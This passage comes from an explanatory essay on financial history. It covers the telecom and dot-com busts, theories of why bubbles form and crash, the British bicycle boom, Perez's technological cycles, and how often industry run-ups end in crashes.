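The Cato Institute's *Who Killed Telecom?* argues that the FCC did more to cause the collapse than the executives did. Regulation may well have limited demand, because few homes had the fast local connections needed to fill the long-distance lines. But the FCC's rules can't explain why so many companies built for a rate of growth that had ended by 1997, or why there was also a glut of undersea cable capacity.

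### Sales that brought in no money

Carriers could keep building after they ran short of cash because equipment makers lent them money to buy equipment. This vendor finance resembles chip suppliers' investments in AI companies today. Suppose a manufacturer lends a new carrier $100 million, and the carrier spends it on the manufacturer's equipment, which cost $60 million to make. The manufacturer reports $100 million in sales and $40 million in profit, although it has only received its own money back. If the carrier goes bankrupt and repays only $10 million, the $40 million profit becomes a $50 million loss.

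Both Lucent and its Canadian rival Nortel lent customers money to buy their equipment. By the fall of 2000, Lucent had committed about $8 billion in loans and guarantees. It had agreed to lend up to $2 billion to Winstar, a new carrier that went bankrupt in April 2001. A court later found that Lucent, to meet its own sales targets, had pressed Winstar to buy equipment it didn't need. When carriers failed, the manufacturers lost both their loans and their customers. By September 2001, Nortel shares bought for $1,000 a year earlier were worth $72.

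Carriers found a way to create revenue without any outside customer. They normally sold long-term capacity as a right to use part of a cable for about 20 years. In a capacity swap, two carriers sold such rights to each other. For example:

1. Carrier A sells carrier B the use of a line for 20 years for $100 million.
2. B sells A the use of a different line for 20 years, also for $100 million. The two payments cancel out.
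3. Each carrier reports $100 million of revenue immediately.
4. Each treats the capacity it bought as an investment and spreads the cost over 20 years, at $5 million a year.

In the first year, each carrier's reported profit rises by $95 million, before subtracting the cost of the capacity it sold. Together they have reported $200 million in sales, but neither has more cash than before.

A swap can make sense if each carrier needs a line where the other has spare capacity. The problem was how carriers reported swaps. Qwest and Global Crossing both made many, including some with each other. Qwest booked the revenue immediately. Global Crossing spread it over many years in its formal accounts, but included the cash it received in a separate measure promoted to investors. In 2004 the US Securities and Exchange Commission accused Qwest of fraudulently reporting $3.8 billion in revenue, partly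 from swaps. Qwest paid a $250 million penalty without admitting the charges.

WorldCom's fraud was simpler. It recorded some of the fees it paid to use other companies' lines, an ordinary running cost, as capital expenditure. A company that pays $1 billion in such fees should report $1 billion less profit that year, but if it pretends to have bought something that will last ten years, it reports only $100 million less. WorldCom had signed long leases for capacity because it expected much more traffic, so some of the costs it hid came from that forecast. The fraud came to about $11 billion, and WorldCom's chief executive, Bernie Ebbers, received a 25-year prison sentence.

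Odlyzko thinks that insiders could see the lack of demand by 2001 and that creative accounting delayed the financial collapse until 2002. Outsiders had one clue, which was that WorldCom told some people its heavy spending on construction was over and told others its network would grow tenfold a year.

### What happened to the fiber

In June 2001 only about 5% of the fiber in the ground was active, according to the Deseret News' *Economy's slump idles 95% of fiber-optic lines*. A year later Dreazen reported a figure of 2.7% for the United States. These figures make the waste look worse than it was, because digging a trench costs so much that it makes sense to put in plenty of spare strands. But the spare capacity really was enormous. In late 2002 all of the internet traffic on American backbones averaged about 300 billion bits a second, by an estimate of Odlyzko's in Laser Focus World's *An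 unsolved mystery*. One fiber with 80 channels could have carried more than twice that. (Real networks need many more, since traffic has peaks and goes to different places.)

Resale prices were correspondingly low. A transatlantic cable that the carrier 360networks had built for $850 million sold for $18 million, about 2% of its cost. The equipment already running on it could carry 192 billion bits a second, almost three times the average internet traffic across the Atlantic.

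A sale like this hurt the owners of every other cable, because the buyer could undercut them. This cable cost $10 million a year to run. To cover that and earn 10% on the original $850 million, an owner needed revenue of $95 million a year. An owner who had paid $18 million needed only $11.8 million, so it could charge about an eighth as much and earn the same return. Dreazen warned in 2002 that carriers that shed their debts in bankruptcy could undercut those that had stayed solvent and bankrupt them too.

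People with cash to spend after the crash were in a much better position than the original investors. Level 3's shares had lost more than 95% of their value when a group led by Warren Buffett invested $500 million, which let the company start buying weaker rivals. Customers gained even before the bankruptcies. SWITCH, the Swiss university network, had at times spent more on its link to America than on the rest of its network. In the second half of 2000 it increased that link's capacity almost fivefold. Traffic kept growing at its usual rate of about 88% a year, and users got a faster, less congested connection.

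Optimists expected demand to catch up with capacity soon. In 2001 Coffman and Odlyzko thought there might be a rough balance within a few years. *Is too much fiber not enough?* (Hardy, 2002) reported that in May 2002 fiber manufacturers and their trade association were even predicting a shortage, though they had an obvious interest in saying so. By Odlyzko's figures, potential capacity had grown about 125 times as much as demand since 1997. Even if all traffic had doubled every year from then on, demand would have needed seven years to close that gap, and longer if WDM kept improving.

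WorldCom's forecasts had meanwhile become too low. Vint Cerf, one of the internet's designers and a senior vice president at WorldCom, told Dreazen that traffic might grow by as little as 40% in 2003. Odlyzko's later estimates imply that it grew by more than 75%.

Much of the fiber from around 2000 probably never carried any data, because better fiber came on the market before anyone needed it. This is only Odlyzko's impression from talking to people in the industry, and he has asked for real figures. Carriers often buried four pipes and put fiber in only one. The three empty pipes may have been more useful than the unused fiber, because some carriers later used them for the newer kind.

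## Internet company shares, 1995–2002

Investors who paid for the excess fiber also bought shares in companies that hoped to do business over it. The Nasdaq Composite index covers shares on the Nasdaq exchange, where many young American technology companies trade. It closed at 1,005 on August 9, 1995, the day the browser company Netscape first sold shares to the public. It reached a record close of 5,048.62 on March 10, 2000, then fell 78% to 1,114 by October 2002. Goldfarb and Kirsch, in *Bubbles and Crashes*, put the loss at $4.4 trillion. Adjusted for inflation, the index didn't return to its peak until January 2018.

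Internet company shares rose and fell much faster than the Nasdaq as a whole. Ofek and Richardson's *DotCom Mania* tracked 400 of these companies with an equally weighted index.

| Date | Index of internet shares |
|---|---|
| December 31, 1997 | 100 |
| November 30, 1998 | 200 |
| November 30, 1999 | 830 |
| March 1, 2000 | 1,030 |
| April 30, 2000 | 430 |

That last fall, of 58%, took two months. Shares in Britain's established railways needed more than five years to lose as much after 1845. By the end of 2000 internet shares were about 80% below their peak. (Ofek and Richardson write that the gains since 1998 had completely disappeared by then, but that would take a fall of 90%.)

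### eToys and Amazon

Most internet retailers followed a strategy called "get big fast". They sold cheaply and advertised heavily, expecting costs to fall and profits to follow once they had enough customers. In February 2000 the toy seller eToys was worth $7.7 billion, 35% more than Toys "R" Us, although its sales for 1999 were only $30 million. Toys "R" Us sold that much in a day and made an annual profit of $376 million. The eToys share price fell from $86 in February to $6.25 in November, and investors would no longer provide the money it needed to keep going. It closed in March 2001.

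Amazon used the same strategy and survived. In March 2000 its market value was 88 times its book value (its assets minus its liabilities). Its first profitable year was 2003. In April 2004 its shares cost about the same as in April 2000 (Pástor and Veronesi, 2004, *Was There a Nasdaq Bubble in the Late 1990s?*). Someone who bought in April 2000 had waited four years to break even and was 32% behind an investor who had earned 10% a year elsewhere. Anyone who had paid more had to wait longer. Amazon's business did well over those four years, but shareholders had already paid for that success when they bought their shares.

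### Why uncertainty can raise a price

In 1999 the fund manager Bill Miller defended Amazon's share price by saying that "being wrong isn't very costly, and being right has a high payoff". The financial economists Ľuboš Pástor and Pietro Veronesi turned this idea into a formal argument that Nasdaq prices might have been reasonable even at the peak. It goes roughly like this:

1. If a company's payments to shareholders grow at a steady rate forever, their present value is next year's payment divided by the difference between the discount rate and the growth rate.
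2. As growth gets closer to the discount rate, the value shoots up. An extra point of growth therefore adds more than a lost point subtracts.
3. If investors don't know how fast a company will grow, its value is an average over the possibilities, and the best ones pull the average up.
4. Investors learn the growth rate from the company's results. If these are poor, the price falls, even though the earlier price was fair given what anyone knew.

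Suppose a company will pay out $10 million next year, and investors think it is equally likely to grow 8% a year forever or not to grow at all.

| Yearly growth | Value at a 10% discount rate | Value at a 15% discount rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $100m | $67m |
| 4%, known for certain | $167m | $91m |
| 8% | $500m | $143m |
| Even chance of 0% or 8% | $300m | $105m |

Expected growth is 4% in both the second and last rows, but at a 10% discount rate, uncertainty about growth adds 80% to the value. If the company then does not grow, its price drops from $300 million to $100 million, even though no one made a mistake. At a 15% discount rate, uncertainty adds only 15%. The discount rate matters because the extra return investors demanded for holding shares rather than safe bonds seems to have been unusually low in the late 1990s.

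The example explains a single company's crash more easily than an index's. If a thousand such companies had independent prospects, about half would rise to $500 million, the rest would fall to $100 million, and the total would barely change. For the whole Nasdaq to fall by 78%, investors must have been uncertain about something its companies had in common, such as how profitable online business would be. Pástor and Veronesi therefore treat the Nasdaq as one very large company.

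On March 10, 2000, Nasdaq companies were worth 8.55 times their book value. The table shows the model's results, assuming that investors wanted an extra 3% a year for holding shares and expected Nasdaq companies to earn 3 percentage points a year more on their book value than companies on the older exchanges. Uncertainty is the standard deviation of that advantage, so a figure of 3 means that investors saw about a two-in-three chance that it would be between 0 and 6 points. Volatility measures how much share prices rise and fall.

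| Uncertainty, in points | Market value ÷ book value | Yearly volatility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.87 | 25% |
| 3 | 7.41 | 40% |
| 3.38 | 8.55 | 47% |
| Actual, 2000 | 8.55 | 41–47% |

The level of uncertainty that explains the price also produces about the right volatility, which is the best evidence for the argument. It isn't conclusive, because prices that depended on the public's changing moods would also have been volatile. The assumed 3-point advantage was optimistic too. At the end of 1999, Nasdaq companies were earning 10% a year on their book value, against almost 19% for companies on the older exchanges. For the assumption to hold, Nasdaq companies would have had to overtake the others and stay ahead for about 20 years. Pástor and Veronesi point out that drug companies averaged 25% for 45 years, but they chose that industry knowing how well it had done.

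The results vary by company. Uncertainty about future profitability is enough to explain the prices of Microsoft, Intel and Dell, without assuming they would be more profitable than old-economy companies. Explaining Yahoo's price requires assuming that investors expected its profitability to be 4 percentage points higher than that of old-economy companies for about 15 years. On that assumption, they were giving it a 1-in-152 chance of matching Microsoft's profitability. For Amazon, the required advantage is about 10 points. Pástor and Veronesi claim only that the prices don't prove investors were irrational, not that investors were fully rational.

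The model can explain the fall only if there was also bad news, and there was plenty. Nasdaq companies' return on book value dropped from 9% in 1999 to −3% in 2000 and about −20% in 2001. But some of this drop was a delayed effect of high share prices. JDS Uniphase, for example, lost more than $50 billion in 2001, mostly because it wrote down the value of companies it had paid too much for. Investors could learn little from such a loss about how profitable the internet would be.

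### When the risk spreads to everyone

Pástor and Veronesi (2009), in *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices*, offered a second explanation: share prices can fall because a technology is succeeding. While only a few small companies use a technology, its failure would hardly affect anyone else, so investors can protect themselves by holding many companies' shares. Once the whole economy is about to adopt it, everyone's income depends on how well it works. Investors can't diversify away from that risk, so they demand a higher return, which lowers share prices.

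Suppose a company will pay out $10 million next year and grow 4% a year. At a 10% discount rate, it is worth $167 million. Good news then raises expected growth to 5%, but it also makes the whole economy likely to adopt the technology, which raises the discount rate to 12%. The good news has therefore lowered the company's value by 14%, to $143 million.

People who look back at technological revolutions keep seeing this pattern because they study the technologies that succeeded. Investors at the time couldn't know which technologies would succeed, so they had no reason to expect a fall.

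Pástor and Veronesi tested the idea on American railroads before the Civil War and on the internet. Share prices fell before and during 1857, soon after railroads had begun to expand west of the Mississippi, and railroad shares fell more than others. In the 1850s railroad shares also began to move much more closely with the rest of the market, as they should if a risk is spreading. The Nasdaq's sensitivity to the wider market doubled between 1997 and 2002. But the financial panic of 1857 could have caused some of the same changes, and Campbell and Turner found that the theory didn't fit Britain's Railway Mania well.

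Gutierrez and Ready (2026), in *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices Revisited*, raise a more basic objection. In one version of the model, the economy decides on a date fixed in advance whether to adopt the technology. In the other, it can adopt at any time. Gutierrez and Ready reran both versions with the original computer code and found that, with the original settings, prices rise and then fall only when the date is fixed. Just before that date, a little good news can change the likely outcome from no adoption to immediate adoption, so the risk jumps. Without a fixed date, the risk builds up gradually, and the good news always raises prices more than the risk lowers them.

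The 2009 explanation also requires profits to keep improving while share prices fall. Gutierrez and Ready found that dot-com companies' profits fell along with their share prices, which counts against the 2009 explanation but is what the earlier one predicts.

### Pessimists who couldn't bet

An investor who thinks a share is overpriced can sell it short, which means borrowing the share, selling it, and hoping to buy it back for less before returning it. If few people can do this, the price depends mostly on optimistic investors.

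Suppose 100 people would each buy one share in a company. The most optimistic thinks it is worth $100, the next $99, and so on down to $1. If 20 shares are for sale, the price will be about $81. If another 40 come on the market, the price would have to fall to about $41 to attract 60 buyers, even though nobody has changed their mind. The extra shares could come from short sellers or from insiders, the founders, managers and early backers who own most of a new company. Insiders usually agree to a "lock-up", which stops them from selling for about six months after the company goes public.

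Ofek and Richardson think this happened to internet shares. In February 2000, 46% of them were among the most expensive tenth of all shares to borrow. The largest pension funds held about half as much in internet companies as the market average, so ordinary investors held relatively more. Some institutions held more too. Internet companies made up 52% of the $222 million in shares that Yale University reported. Internet shares typically rose 125% on their first day of trading when there were few large trades, the kind that institutions make, and 27% when there were many.

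Borrowing a typical internet share to sell it short cost only about half a percentage point a year more than borrowing other shares, although lenders may have had few available at that price. Many pessimists who could have bet against internet shares were probably afraid to. Someone who sold the internet index short at the end of November 1998 would have lost more than three times the original stake within a year.

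Internet companies' shares fell about 9% relative to the internet index in the four weeks around the end of a lock-up. Ofek and Richardson also report a longer-term effect that brings the total to as much as 35% for the period before March 2000. Most of that total, however, reflects the end of the shares' earlier outperformance. They had been beating the index by 0.23% a day, and afterwards they only kept up with it.

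By the summer of 2000 lock-ups had ended on almost $300 billion of internet shares, many of them in the months around the crash. Ofek and Richardson argue that the new sellers overwhelmed the optimists. Insiders reported selling much less, about $52 million per company in the seven months after a lock-up ended, which would be roughly $16 billion for the 305 companies in the sample. Actual sales were higher, because venture capital funds often passed their shares on to their own investors, who could sell without reporting it.

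### Palm and 3Com

On March 2, 2000, the network equipment maker 3Com sold about 5% of its subsidiary Palm, which made handheld computers, to the public. It planned to give the other 95% to its own shareholders later that year, at about 1.525 Palm shares for each 3Com share. Palm closed at $95.06 on its first day, and 3Com closed at $81.81. Lamont and Thaler (2003), in *Can the Market Add and Subtract?*, work out what this implied:

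Palm shares due to the owner of one 3Com share: 1.525 × $95.06 = $144.97

Implied value of everything else 3Com owned: $81.81 − $144.97 = −$63.16

Share prices implied that 3Com, excluding its Palm shares, was worth minus $22 billion, based on about 350 million 3Com shares. Yet 3Com was profitable, had no debt and held more than $10 a share in cash and securities. The day after it distributed the Palm shares to its shareholders, the remaining company had a market value of $5 billion.

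In theory, an investor could buy one 3Com share, borrow and sell 1.525 Palm shares, and have $63.16 left over. When 3Com distributed its Palm shares, the investor could use them to repay the loan and keep the rest of 3Com for nothing. *The Wall Street Journal* and *The New York Times* explained the discrepancy the next day, but it lasted until May because Palm shares were hard to borrow. At first the brokers and institutions that held many of them generally agreed not to lend them. As more became available to borrow, short sellers sold them and the gap narrowed. By July short sales had reached 148% of the shares trading, which was possible because the same share could be lent, sold and lent again.

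This explains why nobody corrected Palm's price, but not why investors paid it. On March 17, a Palm share cost $55.25, but an investor could have used options (contracts to buy or sell at a set price later) to get the equivalent of a share in November for 23% less. Lamont and Thaler conclude that the people who owned the $2.5 billion of traded Palm shares were irrational or badly informed. They found five similar cases among 18 companies that sold part of a subsidiary between 1996 and 2000 and promised to distribute the rest.

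Cherkes, Jones and Spatt (2024) argue in *A Solution to the Palm–3Com Spinoff Puzzles* that the market priced the two stocks reasonably. The owner of a traded Palm share could lend it to short sellers for a high fee, but 3Com couldn't legally lend the Palm shares it held, so a traded share was worth more than one held by 3Com. 3Com's planned distribution of its Palm shares also depended on a favorable tax ruling, and its board could cancel it.

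At the first day's prices, these two things had to account for $41 of Palm's $95 share price just to bring the value of the rest of 3Com up to zero. A share lent until the planned deadline of December 1 would have earned about $41 at 60% a year, the highest fee that Cherkes and colleagues report, but less than half that at the 25% they report for most of April. Not every owner could collect the fee, since somebody had to own each share without lending it out. Cherkes and colleagues admit that this is still a puzzle, and suggest that such owners doubted the distribution would happen.

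The two sides disagree about whether the buyers were sensible, but on either account Palm's $54 billion market value was misleading, because the price of a few hard-to-borrow shares was a poor guide to the value of the other 95%. As with the fund premiums of 1929, the comparison doesn't depend on a forecast of the company's profits.

### Were there too many start-ups?

Goldfarb, Kirsch and Michael Pfarrer estimated that entrepreneurs founded about 50,000 dot-coms between 1998 and 2002. The internet index covers 400 companies, less than 1% of that number, so its collapse can't show what happened to most start-ups.

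Even a high failure rate wouldn't prove that there were too many internet companies. If a start-up costs $2 million and one in a thousand ends up worth $4 billion, investors in all thousand double their money, although 999 fail. But spreading money this way only works if the companies try different things. Goldfarb and Kirsch describe a whole sector pursuing the same strategy, "get big fast", with Webvan in groceries, CDNow in music and Value America in general retail. eToys tried to sell every kind of toy to everyone instead of starting with a profitable niche. When a shared strategy like this fails, it fails for almost everyone who tried it. The money wasted at eToys is better evidence of too much investment in one plan than of too many companies.

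Goldfarb and Kirsch blame the boom partly on inexperienced investors. Venture capitalists with less than five years in the business made 10% of the industry's investments in the early 1990s and 40% by 2000. Their wider claim that inexperienced investors help to cause bubbles is harder to test, because they count a boom and bust as a bubble only if it had an influx of such investors.

### Which shares each explanation fits

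Uncertainty about growth is most convincing as an explanation for the share prices of large technology companies. Microsoft, Cisco, Intel and Dell were together worth about $1.5 trillion in March 2000. Shares in companies that size are usually easy to borrow, so a shortage of short sellers can't explain much of their price. The model can account for all four companies' prices without far-fetched assumptions, though that doesn't show investors were reasoning this way.

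Limits on selling better explain the prices of internet companies that had just gone public, when few of their shares were trading and most of the rest were locked up. They also help explain the speed of the crash, because investors probably could not have learned enough about long-run growth in two months to justify a 58% fall. Palm is the extreme case, but only $2.5 billion of its shares were trading. Amazon is harder to classify. Only extraordinary profits could have justified its price, and the company later succeeded, but that doesn't show how likely success was in 2000.

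Companies disclosed their lock-ups when they went public, so investors could have worked out roughly when insiders would be free to sell. Someone who did this and sold the internet index short at the end of November 1999 would have been down 24% on March 1, 2000, and up 48% by the end of April.

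## What the historical cases share and where they differ

This table compares the earlier booms and adds the British bicycle boom of the 1890s. A demand error is a large gap between the demand investors or builders counted on and the actual demand.

| Boom | What the technology achieved | Demand error | Main financial innovation | Reliance on debt | Investors' result | Wider damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
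| British railways, 1830s | A profitable first network | Small | Part-paid shares | Modest | Good, after several bad years | Panic in 1837, but most lines went ahead |
| British railways, 1840s | A much larger network | Revenue a quarter of what investors implicitly expected | Trading in scrip on a 10% deposit | Modest, but shareholders owed future calls | Shares fell about 65% | Crisis in 1847, limited damage |
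| British railways, 1860s | 50% more track | New lines earned too little | Lloyd's bonds, finance companies | High, partly hidden | Heavy losses | Panic of 1866 |
| American railroads, to 1873 | Twice as much track in eight years | Lines ran ahead of settlement | Railroad bonds for households | Very high | Defaults on 36% of corporate bonds | Banking crisis, long depression |
| British bicycles, 1890s | A comfortable bicycle | Demand soon faded | Little new | Low | Shares fell 76% | Mostly local |
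| American shares, 1920s | Electricity in 68% of homes, radio in 40% | None clear before the Depression | Layered holding companies and funds | High | Shares fell 85% | Great Depression, which had other causes too |
| Telecom, 1996–2002 | Far more data per fiber | Traffic doubled yearly, not every 100 days | Vendor finance, capacity swaps | High | About $2 trillion lost | Half a million jobs, no banking crisis |
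| Internet shares, 1995–2002 | Mass use of the web | Profits came later and to fewer companies | Public sale of loss-making start-ups | Low | Shares fell about 80% | Mild recession |

The technology worked in all eight cases, so its success can't explain why investors did well in one and badly in the others. Investors who held on clearly did well only in the British railways of the 1830s, where revenue forecasts were about right. But getting demand right wasn't enough in the 1920s. People who bought RCA shares at their peak lost nearly all the money they put in, even though they made no obvious mistake about how many Americans wanted a radio.

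The harm to the wider economy depended partly on debt. In *The Bubble Triangle*, the opening chapter of *Boom and Bust* (2020), the financial historians William Quinn and John Turner argue that the damage depends on a bubble's size and how closely it is tied to the rest of the economy, usually through banks. They cite estimates that banking crises since 1970 have cost between 15% and 25% of a year's GDP. The telecom boom was also financed by debt, but bondholders and equipment makers took much of the loss, and there was no bank run like that of 1873.

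Quinn and Turner compare a bubble to a fire. The oxygen is assets that are easy to trade, the fuel is plentiful money or credit, and the heat is people buying in the hope of a quick resale. A bubble needs all three, and a new technology or a government policy provides the spark. Most of the cases fit this description, but credit didn't have to be cheap. Interest rates were low before the peaks of 1845 and 1896, but borrowers paid high rates in the booms of the 1860s and 1920s.

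### The bicycle boom

In 1895 British bicycle makers couldn't keep up with demand, mainly because the air-filled tire had made cycling much more comfortable. The next year they produced about 750,000 bicycles. In *Wheeler-Dealers*, a later chapter of the same book, Quinn and Turner (2020) count nearly 700 cycle companies that went public between 1895 and 1897.

Quinn (2016), in *Technological Revolutions and Speculative Finance*, built a daily index of bicycle, tire and tube shares from old newspapers. The index rose 262% between January and May 1896, then fell 76% by the end of 1898. The takeover of the Pneumatic Tyre Company caused particular excitement. Promoters bought it in April 1896 for £3 million, ten times the face value of its shares. They added some smaller firms' patents and a month later sold the combined business to the public as Dunlop for £5 million. About four-fifths of Dunlop's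 recorded assets were intangibles such as patents and goodwill.

The first part of the rise was reasonable. Quinn found that until May 1896 share prices were too low given how fast dividends were about to grow. The average dividend rose from under 4% of face value in 1895 to more than 12.5% in 1896, even leaving out a company whose promoter seems to have paid a 100% dividend from his own pocket. By 1899 it had fallen to 1.4%. From October 1896, share prices implied that dividends would shrink, but dividends shrank even faster than prices implied. New companies kept arriving, so the industry's total market value didn't peak until April 1897, almost a year after the index. Railway construction in the 1840s also peaked well after share prices did.

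Most of the companies failed. Of the 134 whose fate Quinn could trace, 113 no longer existed in their original form by 1910, and shares in the bankrupt ones last traded at about 4% of face value. Shareholders took most of the losses, and the wider economy stayed stable. Some survivors moved into newer industries, as Rover did with cars and Triumph with motorcycles.

The damage may have stayed small because the companies had raised their money from shareholders instead of banks, or because the boom itself was small. Cycle companies launched in 1896 raised about £17 million, whereas railways had spent £43.9 million in 1847 alone, when the economy was much smaller.

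Quinn also used the bicycle boom to test Pástor and Veronesi's theory about risks that spread to the whole economy. The theory predicts that cycle shares would move more closely with the rest of the market as bicycles caught on, but the shares showed almost no correlation with the market at any stage. Quinn concluded that the theory of Carlota Perez, a Venezuelan social scientist, fits the boom better.

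### Perez's order of events

Perez (2009), in *Technological roots and structural implications of the double bubble*, describes five technological revolutions since 1771. Each took more than fifty years and followed the same course:

1. A new technology appears when the older industries are running out of profitable ways to grow.
2. During an installation period of two or three decades, investors fund competing companies and new infrastructure. The early successes attract more money than there are good projects.
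3. Investors stop looking for dividends and start looking for rising prices. Share prices lose touch with profits and eventually collapse.
4. Governments change the rules for finance, and control of investment passes from financiers to the companies that produce things.
5. In the deployment period, the technology spreads through the rest of the economy until its possibilities run out.

Perez gives the dates below, except that the recessions come from a later chart by Perez and the number of years is calculated.

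| Revolution | Start | Collapse | Years between | Recession |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factories and canals | 1771 | 1793 | 22 | 1793–97 |
| Steam and railways | 1829 | 1847 | 18 | 1848–50 |
| Steel and heavy engineering | 1875 | 1890–93 | 15–18 | 1890–95 |
| Cars, oil and mass production | 1908 | 1929 | 21 | 1929–33 in Europe, 1929–43 in America |
| Computers and telecoms | 1971 | 2000 and 2007–08 | 29–37 | From 2007 |

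The Railway Mania fits this scheme well, because Britain's network more than tripled after the crash. The telecom and internet booms fit too, since people later used both technologies far more than in 2000.

The 1920s fit Perez's pattern less well. She puts the car at the center of that period's technological revolution and electrical engineering in the one before it, yet electric utilities and radio were among investors' favorites in 1929. Electricity also came into wide use before the crash rather than after it, reaching most American homes by the end of the 1920s.

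The other four cases come at the wrong time:

- **The 1830s railways** came too early to be the climax of their revolution. Perez allows for smaller booms along the way, but this one was large, and it paid its investors.
- **The 1860s railways** came during what Perez calls the Victorian Boom, when producers should have been in charge. The contractors' lines depended on lawyers and finance companies.
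- **The American crash of 1873** came two years before the next revolution began.
- **The bicycle boom** came just after the collapse of 1890–93, when deployment should have been starting.

The bicycle boom therefore supports Perez's account of how share prices diverge from profits, but not of when this happens. Quinn also treats the low interest rates of 1896, the lowest for decades, as evidence for Perez's theory. But Perez distinguishes technology bubbles, which start with exciting opportunities, from bubbles that start with easy credit.

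Perez also thinks countries can go through a revolution at different times, so 1873 might count as America catching up with Britain. If we allow for that and for smaller early booms, it's hard to think of a boom that would contradict the scheme.

Perez's model gives an order of events but is not much use for predicting when they will happen. The collapse came 15 to 37 years after the start of each technological revolution, and the recessions that have ended lasted two to 14 years. Perez has also had to extend the current turning point. Her 2002 book placed it at the dot-com crash, but in *Technological Revolutions and the Role of Government in Unleashing Golden Ages* (2012), she wrote that the world was at the turning point then. In 2019 she compared the present to the 1930s, with two frenzies over and no golden age yet, according to Stratechery, a newsletter by the technology analyst Ben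 Thompson. Her website's press page lists an August 2025 column about her work called "Brace for a crash before the golden age of AI".

Thompson suspected that the golden age had already happened, in the two decades after 2000, when billions of people got internet access and companies like Apple and Amazon earned excellent returns. Both readings fit the facts. Perez can reply that a golden age is never automatic, because each one has depended on government choices, such as policies that encouraged suburban home ownership after the Second World War. That may well be true, but it makes the scheme even harder to use for forecasting.

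### Are such booms worth their cost?

*Kindleberger Cycles* (Morck, 2021) argues that society can gain from these booms even when investors lose. It collects estimates that corporate research returns 10% to 15% a year to the company that pays for it, but well over 40% to society as a whole, because other companies and customers benefit too. Suppose a project costs $100 million and would bring its company $8 million a year and everyone else $32 million. If investors want a 10% return, the company will turn the project down because it falls $2 million a year short, and society will go without the full $40 million a year.

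Patents and subsidies are the usual remedies for underinvestment in innovation, but Morck thinks they often work badly. Strong patents can stop other people from building on an invention, and officials aren't good at picking winners. Booms increase investment because nobody can really calculate what a new technology is worth, so investors copy people who have already made money from it and fund projects that a careful investor would refuse. Morck thinks booms are especially useful for building networks. A telephone is useless to someone who owns the only one, so a network needs many people to invest at once, and it is still there after a crash.

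According to *The Bubble Triangle*, William Janeway, a venture capitalist who did very well in the dot-com years, similarly argues that several valuable technologies would not have been developed without bubbles.

Morck cites a model by the economist Kevin Lansing in which a technology boom is worth its cost if the return to society is more than 2.5 times the private return. A social return of 40% and a private return of 15% give a ratio of about 2.7, and many estimates are higher. But the ratio varies a lot by industry. One study found a very large gap between the two returns in drugs and computers, but little or none in general machinery.

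These are mostly average returns on research, and the extra money invested in a boom may earn much less. For example, the York and North Midland's mania-era lines would have needed a return to society of five times their private return if authorized in 1845, and more than 30 times if authorized in 1846, to match even the 3% on government bonds. Morck does cite evidence that research spending rises faster than other investment during booms, partly because young companies that can't borrow can sell shares. This supports the argument more for the 1990s than for the railways.

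It's also hard to know what companies would have built without a boom. Morck points out that the power grids survived the crash of 1929, but the share boom probably didn't pay for much of them, since American investment in buildings and equipment hardly grew during it. A boom can also set a technology back. In 1882 London investors rushed into electric-lighting shares and soon regretted it. The engineer Alexander Siemens later blamed exaggerated expectations for the slow development of electrical engineering in Britain.

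Railway historians are skeptical too. Quinn told Harford that Britain got a very inefficient network, which still causes problems today, because it relied on a bubble while much of Europe used central planning. Even in the 1830s, the *Edinburgh Review* complained that two, three or four companies were often starting rival lines between the same places. Odlyzko told Harford that it's debatable whether the benefits to society in the 1860s outweighed the investors' losses.

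Harford's article gives no estimate of how much a planned network would have saved, so this doesn't settle the question, but it does suggest that the answer depends on the technology. Quinn regards the bicycle boom as useful. The difference from railways makes sense, because ten bicycle factories can compete for customers all over the country, while two railways between the same towns mostly split the same traffic.

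Morck and the skeptics largely agree that a bust does more damage when debt has funded the boom. Morck cites estimates that financial crises have cost between 2.4% and 20% of GDP, and suggests that limiting credit during a boom can confine the losses to the stock market. Quinn told Harford that a bust does limited damage when banks stay out of the boom, as he thinks they did in the 1840s.

### Does finance drive technology?

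The case for useful booms assumes that easy money produces more technology, but new technology also attracts money. In *The coevolution of financial and technological innovations*, Cong and colleagues (2026) looked at examples from the past 5,000 years and found that finance and technology influenced each other. They think that for most of that time, technology mainly changed finance. For instance, better ships and navigation made long voyages possible, and merchants then developed shares and insurance to spread the risk. Finance has had more influence on technology since industrialization, and Cong and colleagues believe it now increasingly drives innovation. As they acknowledge, much of their evidence is anecdotal, so it can show that influence runs in both directions but not how often each occurs.

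A better test would be a change in finance unrelated to any new invention. The closest example in the survey is from 1979, when the US Department of Labor made it easier for pension funds to invest in venture capital. The venture capital industry then grew quickly and funded many technology companies. But the following year Congress made it easier to patent university inventions, which gave venture capitalists more to invest in and makes the effect of the 1979 change hard to isolate.

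The British bicycle boom allows a rough check on whether invention or the share boom came first. Patents related to cycles and tires rose from 595 in 1890 to 2,607 in 1893, well before the share boom, so the boom can't have caused that increase. They then fell to 2,038 in 1895 and more than doubled to 4,269 in 1896, the year share prices peaked. The money may have encouraged more invention, or promoters may have wanted more patents to sell to the public.

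In the British railway boom of the 1860s, new ways of raising money came first, but they mainly funded more of the same kind of track. Cong and colleagues' example of cryptocurrency is a more promising case of finance driving technology. Cryptocurrency began as a financial innovation, but it created a growing market for graphics chips and helped Nvidia grow and develop them further. AI companies now train their models on chips descended from these.

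## How often technology booms end in a crash

The booms compared so far are famous partly because most of them ended badly, so they can't show how often booms crash. To estimate that, researchers have to define a boom, find every case that fits, and check what happened next. Their estimates of the crash rate range from about 10% to about 75%, and much of the disagreement comes from differing definitions.

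### Forty American run-ups

Greenwood and colleagues made one of the most careful counts. They sorted American companies into 48 industries, using share prices from 1926 to 2014, and left out any industry with fewer than ten companies. To count as a run-up, an industry had to meet three conditions:

1. Its shares returned at least 100% in two years, with larger companies counting for more.
2. They beat the whole stock market by at least 100 percentage points over the same two years.
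3. They returned at least 50% over five years, which excludes industries that were only recovering from a slump.

The count starts in the first month an industry qualifies, and the same industry can't qualify again for two years. A crash is a fall of at least 40% from any point in those two years.

Forty run-ups qualified between 1928 and 2012, and 21 of them (53%) crashed. By comparison, an American industry had a 14% chance of crashing in an ordinary two-year period.

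| Run-ups | Average return after one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|
| 21 that crashed | −5% | −42% |
| 19 that didn't | +21% | +46% |
| All 40 | +7% | 0% |

The gains and losses almost exactly cancel out, which is why Greenwood and colleagues side with Fama on average returns but not on crashes.

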